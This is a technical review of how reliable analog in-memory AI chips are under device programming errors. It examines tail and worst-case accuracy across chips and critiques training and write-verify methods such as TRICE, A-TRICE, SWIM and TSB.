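Few researchers have measured a network's accuracy on several copies of an analog chip. Joshi and colleagues used one phase-change prototype, and Le Gallo and colleagues characterized the cores of a single chip. Wan and colleagues ran each of their networks on a single resistive-memory chip, and Wei and colleagues simulated their tasks with an error model taken from one test chip. The large speech network in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* occupied five chips, but the chips held different parts of the network, so together they provide only one measurement of its accuracy.

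If every tested chip works, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is:

| Chips tested without a failure | Upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 299 | 1% |

The table assumes that the chips are a random sample of production. Five chips from the same part of a wafer would reveal less than five random ones. Comparisons between chips are unusual, and although Raghav and colleagues tested five copies of the capacitive chip, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 45% even if none had failed.

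Researchers could learn more from the chips they already have by reprogramming them. The image classifier that Wan and colleagues tested uses 553,524 devices. They estimate that a fully integrated circuit would need 56 microseconds to program each device, so a complete pass would take about 31 seconds. If each reprogramming included three passes and the half-hour wait that they allow before testing, 299 reprogrammings would take about a week. Each device would receive fewer than 8,000 pulses in total, far below the roughly 10 million writes that Yan and colleagues give as the typical endurance of resistive memory.

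Such an experiment would use real devices instead of simulated ones to set a limit that 99% of the programming errors on that chip fall within. It would not include variation between chips, because a chip-wide shift has only one value per chip, no matter how many millions of devices the chip contains.

An engineer can measure that shift without accuracy tests by reading out a chip's conductances and averaging their errors. With 61,706 devices and a typical error of 1.7% of the full range, the average is accurate to about 0.007%, so a shared shift of 0.17% would stand out. The spread of these averages across chips gives the correlation. If the shifts are Gaussian, measuring five chips would put their true standard deviation between 0.6 and 2.9 times the measured one, and thirty chips would narrow this to between 0.8 and 1.3 times.

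## Whether methods that raise the mean also raise the tail

Most methods for making a network tolerate device errors aim to raise mean accuracy, and researchers have measured the tail for only a few of them. Training with random errors targets the mean but also raises 1st percentile accuracy a great deal. Worst-case accuracy is much harder to raise. At the usual error bound of 0.03, only LeNet, the small digit classifier, has reached a worst-case accuracy close to its error-free accuracy, and only after training aimed at the worst case.

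### Training with random errors

Noise-injection training exposes a network to simulated device errors while it learns. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random error for every weight and add it to the weight.
2. Run the batch through the altered network and calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.
3. Remove the errors and use the slopes to adjust the original weights.

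Each training batch gets a new error pattern, so training lowers the loss averaged over patterns and gives rare patterns no extra weight. In 100 passes through 60,000 images in batches of 128, a one-in-10,000 pattern would appear in about five of the 47,000 batches.

Training with errors can still help the tail. The average harm from independent errors depends on how sharply the loss curves, so this training favors weights around which the loss is flatter. The flatter loss reduces the harm on chips with unusually harmful errors as well as on ordinary ones.

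In the percentile paper, Yan and colleagues measured the effect on LeNet. The table gives the 1st percentile accuracy, which the network reaches under all but the worst 1% of error patterns. TRICE is their version of noise injection.

| Standard deviation of device error (levels) | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise injection | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.01% | 98.86% | 98.94% |
| 0.05 | 93.31% | 97.45% | 98.08% |
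| 0.10 | 70.72% | 95.59% | 95.99% |
| 0.15 | 38.15% | 87.60% | 90.58% |
| 0.20 | 19.81% | 66.04% | 77.82% |
| 0.30 | 8.58% | 23.09% | 38.51% |

At a device error level of 0.20, Gaussian noise injection raised the 1st-percentile accuracy by 46 points, and TRICE added another 12. At a level of 0.10, noise injection raised it more than halving the device errors would have with ordinary training.

TRICE helped most where LeNet was already failing. Its largest advantage over Gaussian noise was 15.42 points at the 0.30 level, where the accuracy of 38.51% was too low for a digit reader to be useful. At the 0.10 level, the advantage was 0.4 points, which is less than the 0.9-point margin of error that Yan and colleagues give for their percentiles.

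They don't report mean accuracies for these networks, so it is unclear whether the tail rose more than the mean. They also report nothing below the 1st percentile, although 10,000 runs would have been enough to average the worst hundred chips. A method could raise the 1st percentile without changing a failure that affects one chip in 10,000.

### Limiting how errors grow

*CorrectNet* describes a different approach, which stops errors from growing as they pass through the layers. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, such as one caused by errors in earlier layers. Training adds a penalty meant to keep this constant at or below 1, even with device errors. Under the paper's log-normal error model, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm, this requires the error-free weights to have a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.34.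 Small digital layers, trained separately, correct some of the remaining errors.

On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this raised the mean accuracy of the image classifier VGG16 from 1.69% to 67.01% over 250 simulated chips. Without device errors, the original network reached 70.52%. An automatic search decides where to put the correction layers by maximizing

mean accuracy − standard deviation of accuracy − share of extra weights

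The spread between chips therefore counts for something in the design, but the researchers give no percentile or worst case.

Yan and colleagues did test the approach on the tail. At a device error level of 0.20, it raised LeNet's 1st percentile accuracy to 39.54%, about twice that of ordinary training but far below that of noise injection. At a level of 0.05, it did slightly better than noise injection. The comparison may be unfair to the method. Yan and colleagues describe only the training penalty, so they may have left out the correction layers. Their error model also gives small and large weights errors of the same size, whereas log-normal errors grow with the weight.

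### Right-censored noise

TRICE stands for "training with right-censored Gaussian noise". It draws errors from a Gaussian distribution and replaces any error above a limit with the limit itself. Yan and colleagues set the limit at two standard deviations in all their TRICE experiments, so about 2.3% of the errors are replaced. Negative errors have no limit.

Gaussian noise injection normally uses errors of the size expected on the chip. TRICE instead searches for the best size during training:

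1. Set a range from zero to twice the expected standard deviation. For an expected value of 0.20 level, this is 0 to 0.40.
2. Train three copies of the network for one pass through the data, each with a different noise size. The sizes lie a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the range, here 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30.
3. Estimate each copy's 1st percentile accuracy from 300 simulated chips.
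4. Narrow the range around the best size. If 0.30 wins, the new range is 0.10 to 0.40.
5. Give all three copies the weights of the best one and repeat. When the range is practically a single value, continue with one copy.

The first five passes warm up the networks without changing the range. The search then takes roughly 12 to 30 passes to settle. With only 300 chips, each percentile estimate can easily be several points off, so a bad estimate can permanently exclude the best noise size. Yan and colleagues expect the repeated comparisons to reduce this risk.

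Unlike Gaussian noise injection, this search selects networks by their tail, which may account for much of TRICE's advantage. Right-censored noise reached 75.47% at the 0.20 level without the search, but its settings had been tuned by hand. There is no comparison with Gaussian noise using the same search.

Yan and colleagues found larger gains on two image classifiers for CIFAR-10. Compared with Gaussian noise injection, TRICE raised the 1st percentile by up to 25.09 points for VGG-8 and 26.01 for ResNet-18. They also tested LeNet on two simulated ferroelectric devices whose errors are two or four times as large at the middle levels as at the ends, and found gains of up to 12.34 and 15.61 points. Each of these four figures is the largest gain over a range of error sizes.

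### A theory that does not explain the gain

Yan and colleagues chose right-censored noise because of a calculation for a single weight. If an error e changes the weight, the loss is approximately

f + se + ce²/2

where f is the loss without errors, s is the slope and c is the curvature. They then look for the loss that only the worst 1% of errors exceed. According to their formula, less curvature lowers this loss, and so does a steeper slope in either direction. Noise that averages zero lets training push the slope toward zero, so they wanted noise with a nonzero average.

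The conclusion about the slope depends on an approximation that treats the Gaussian density as equal to its peak value everywhere. Under this approximation, 99% of errors would fall within 1.24 standard deviations of zero. In a real Gaussian distribution, that range contains only 78% of errors, and it takes 2.58 standard deviations to cover 99%.

With a flat density, the range can also be moved sideways without widening it. A slope shifts the lowest point of the loss curve to one side and makes it deeper, so a range centered there appears to have lower losses. With Gaussian errors, moving the range away from zero excludes more errors on one side than it adds on the other, so the range has to widen to hold 99% of them. The table shows how much the loss rises at the start of the worst 1%, with the curvature and standard deviation both set to 1.

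| Slope | Flat density | Gaussian density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 5.03 |

A steeper slope thus makes the 1% tail worse. When the slope is small, increasing it would help only if the tail contained more than about 32% of all errors. The same holds for many weights together, because steeper slopes widen the spread of the loss from chip to chip. The published formula contains q², where q is the share of errors in the tail, but the preceding steps give (1 − q)². With q², the loss at the edge of the tail would fall as the tail became rarer.

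Right-censored noise hardly affects the slope. With a limit of two standard deviations, the noise averages only −0.0085 standard deviations. Even at the largest noise size in the search, the slope this produces for a single weight would lower the loss in the published formula by less than 0.03% of the average harm from curvature. This calculation covers only one weight, but the shift is common to all weights and could add up across a layer.

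One of the experiments also conflicts with the theory. The formula contains only the square of the slope, so left-censored noise, the mirror image of right-censored noise, should work equally well. But at the 0.25 level, right-censored noise gave a 1st percentile at least 8.76 points higher than any other type, including left-censored noise. Yan and colleagues don't say whether they tuned each type equally. TRICE's measured gain doesn't depend on the theory, but without an explanation it is hard to predict which other networks and devices would benefit.

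### Training against the worst pattern

In adversarial weight training, the network learns at each step with the most harmful errors a search can find within the bound, instead of random ones. Yan and colleagues compared this method with noise injection in 2022 and published the comparison again in 2023, with different results for noise injection. Both versions give worst-case accuracy at a bound of 0.03, averaged over three training runs.

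| Network and data | Ordinary training | Noise injection, 2022 version | Noise injection, 2023 version | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 7.35% | 18.58% | 81.58% | 98.26% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27% | 63.71% | 3.71% | 67.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 32.84% | 2.84% | 34.84% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00% | 3.57% | 3.57% | 7.41% |

The differences look like typing errors. For LeNet, two digits are swapped, and for two other networks the first digit is missing from the 2023 figure. The standard deviations for LeNet and ConvNet are the same in both versions, which would be unlikely if the researchers had rerun the experiments.

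It is unclear which figures are correct. Both papers describe adversarial training as only slightly better than noise injection, which fits the 2022 figures for ConvNet and ResNet-18. But the 2023 paper also reports that noise injection raised ConvNet's worst-case accuracy by at most 10 points over a range of bounds, which fits only the 2023 figure. In both sets of figures, noise injection leaves every network at least 17 points below its error-free accuracy, and adversarial training gives higher worst-case accuracy on all four.

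Adversarial training brought LeNet to within one percentage point of its error-free accuracy, but it left ConvNet 18 points short and ResNet-18 about 60 points short on both tasks. The results for ResNet-18 also varied widely between training runs. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard deviation was 8.10 points, more than the average accuracy.

Even the LeNet result is not a guarantee, because a search can miss the worst pattern. Training a network against one search may also make its failures harder for that search to find without making the network much safer. A different search, or a certified bound, would be a better test.

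In the 2022 experiments, the adversarial training that added this protection also lowered error-free accuracy, from 86.47% to 83.00% for ConvNet and from 95.60% to 93.41% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If device errors are small, most chips perform close to the error-free network, so a designer who compared these networks by mean accuracy might well choose the one trained without adversarial training, which has the lower worst-case accuracy.

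### Combining random and adversarial errors

A-TRICE, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines adversarial training with right-censored noise. For each batch, it calculates one loss after moving every weight a small step in the harmful direction and another with right-censored random errors. Training then minimizes

(1 − α) × loss with random errors + α × loss with adversarial errors

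where α sets the balance between them. With α = 1, only the adversarial part remains. The full search can take as long as training a network, so a single step per batch saves a great deal of computation.

The table gives the worst-case accuracy of ConvNet on CIFAR-10 at four error levels, labeled as in the paper:

| Training method | Level 0 | Level 0.10 | Level 0.20 | Level 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
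| Ordinary training | 85.93% | 12.20% | 3.34% | 1.51% |
| TRICE | 84.52% | 34.16% | 8.86% | 4.30% |
| A-TRICE | 84.17% | 56.05% | 16.05% | 10.13% |

TRICE alone raised worst-case accuracy by 22 points at the 0.10 level, so training designed for the percentile can help the worst case too. A-TRICE added another 22 points.

Yan and colleagues label the error levels as standard deviations, but Gaussian errors are unbounded, so they have no worst case. The figure of 1.51% at 0.30 is exactly what their faster search found for ConvNet at a bound of 0.03, so the printed levels are probably ten times the error bound. If so, the 56.05% applies to a bound of 0.01, and at the usual 0.03 A-TRICE does no better than guessing among ten classes.

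Under this reading, there is another conflict. The same paper reports a worst-case accuracy of 67.09% for ConvNet after adversarial training at a bound of 0.03, compared with 10.13% for A-TRICE. Yan and colleagues left adversarial training out of the A-TRICE comparison because they regard it as a special case of A-TRICE. But the earlier adversarial training used the full search instead of a single step, so the two could perform very differently. A direct comparison would show whether adding random errors improves worst-case accuracy or whether the single-step search reduces it.

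### Programming the devices more precisely

Smaller device errors improve every measure of accuracy, but limiting the worst-case loss requires far more precision than improving 1st percentile accuracy. With ordinary training, halving LeNet's device error level from 0.10 to 0.05 raises its 1st percentile accuracy by about 23 points. But to keep the worst-case loss within 5 points, Yan and colleagues had to bound device errors at values ranging from 0.003 for ConvNet to 0.009 for LeNet.

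Real devices may not be able to hold such values. With two 2-bit devices per weight, a bound of 0.003 allows each device an error of 0.009 of a level. On the resistive-memory chip that Wan and colleagues tested, which has a conductance scale of 40 microsiemens, this would be about 0.12 microsiemens. Conductances there still shifted by about 2 microsiemens, 17 times as much, after three rounds of programming. Stricter write-verify can't prevent a shift that happens after the last check.

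Adversarial training relaxed the bound needed to keep the worst-case loss within 5 points, from 0.003 to 0.005 for ConvNet and from 0.005 to 0.008 for ResNet-18. Both relaxed bounds are still several times tighter than 0.03.

### Verifying only the sensitive weights

Write-verify is slow because the chip has to check devices individually. *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) cites an estimate of more than a week to program ResNet-18. The time depends heavily on the circuit. Wan and colleagues estimate 56 microseconds per device for an integrated circuit, and at that rate programming 44 million devices would take about 41 minutes.

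SWIM, short for selective write-verify, saves time by correcting only the weights that matter most:

1. Program all the weights once, without checking them.
2. Rank the weights by the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes.
3. Verify and correct the top 5% of the weights.
4. Measure the network's accuracy on the chip. If it is still too low, continue with the next 5%.

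Calculating all the second derivatives takes about as much computation as one ordinary calculation of the slopes. To check the ranking, Yan and colleagues disturbed LeNet's weights one at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy over 100 random draws. The correlation between this loss and the second derivative was 0.83. Their follow-up, *U-SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2024), reports a correlation of only 0.45 for weight size, a simpler basis for ranking.

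The tests of SWIM measured mean accuracy. For LeNet with a device error of 0.1, 3,000 simulated chips gave:

| Programming method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 97.96% | 0.31 points |
| SWIM, with 10% of the write cycles | 98.49% | 0.08 points |
| Verifying every weight | 98.58% | 0.08 points |

SWIM achieved most of the benefit of full verification with a tenth of the writing, and it reduced the spread between chips just as much. This suggests that the 1st percentile of accuracy rose too. The researchers could have confirmed this by reporting the thirtieth-lowest accuracy from the same simulations.

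U-SWIM explicitly targets the mean. It ranks weights by multiplying each one's second derivative by its expected squared error, which matters for devices that are less accurate at some levels than at others. This ranking comes from the formula given earlier for the average change in loss, which leaves out the pair terms that help determine which chips are unusually bad.

Yan and colleagues argue that the formula is acceptable even for correlated errors because the pair terms are orders of magnitude smaller than the terms for single weights. But there are far more pair terms, because each weight in LeNet forms a pair with 61,705 others. If pair terms were typically a thousandth the size of single-weight terms and all had the same sign, a correlation of 0.01 would make them add up to about 60% of the single-weight total. In practice, pair terms with opposite signs would partly cancel.

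SWIM could even lower worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy depends on a bound on every weight error, and SWIM leaves most weights unverified, so their errors can exceed the bound. A search that allowed these larger errors would probably find more damaging patterns than a search on a fully verified chip, though nobody seems to have tried this.

In their 2026 overview, Qin and colleagues nevertheless present SWIM as a remedy for tail failures. They argue that errors in sensitive weights are more likely to trigger such failures, but they give no new measurements. The accuracy check in step 4 is a better argument for SWIM. A chip with an unlucky error pattern would fail the check and get more corrections, so the procedure would test every chip. The published averages don't measure this benefit because they come from simulations with a fixed amount of writing.

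### Newer methods tested on the mean

The group's later methods also come with average accuracies only. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Feedback Training*, run each training batch through additional noisy calculations and subtract a small share of their results from the network's output:

training output = a × (normal output − β × weighted sum of feedback outputs)

Here *a* scales the result, and *β*, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1, controls the strength of the feedback. In one version, oriented variational forward training, the feedback comes from the same network with larger random errors. In the other, it comes from small classifiers attached to earlier layers. The chip needs no changes because the feedback is used only in training.

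Qin and colleagues report that oriented variational forward training raised mean accuracy by up to 46.71 points over Gaussian noise injection, based on 200 simulated chips. The largest gain, for VGG-8 on handwritten digits, may partly reflect failed training runs. At a device error of 0.35, six of ten training runs with Gaussian noise ended far below the average, while none did with the new method. A designer would notice a failed training run before making any chips, so preventing such failures is a different benefit from protecting against a rare bad chip. On the other five combinations of network and data, the largest gains ranged from 3.22 to 17.21 points.

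*Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents oriented variational forward training on its own and reports the same gains, so it adds no independent evidence. It again gives no percentile or worst case. The lowest of the 200 results would have been enough to set a minimum accuracy that at least 98.5% of chips meet, with 95% confidence.

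Tiny Shared Block adapts the network to the errors of one particular chip, so it could in principle restore accuracy on a chip whose errors are unusually harmful. In *TSB*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2024) first program a partly trained network without verification and read back its errors. They then add a small block of weights after the convolutional layers and train only this block, with the chip's measured errors in place. Because the network reuses the same block, it needs only 0.13% to 0.47% more weights, and only these added weights need write-verify.

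Compared with noise injection alone, the method reduced the average gap to error-free accuracy by a factor of more than 20 for a small digit classifier and for VGG-8, and by a factor of 6.2 for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. But reusing the block repeats its errors throughout the network, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that its weights are sensitive. They assume that write-verify keeps the standard deviation of the block's device errors to 0.4% of the conductance range. A single stuck device in the block could do much more harm than one elsewhere.

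The simulations also provide little evidence about unlucky chips. Each result averages 200 draws, but these vary only the small errors in the block and keep the errors in the rest of the network fixed. Qin and colleagues repeated each experiment at least five times, so a result may cover as few as five different chips, probably all ordinary ones.
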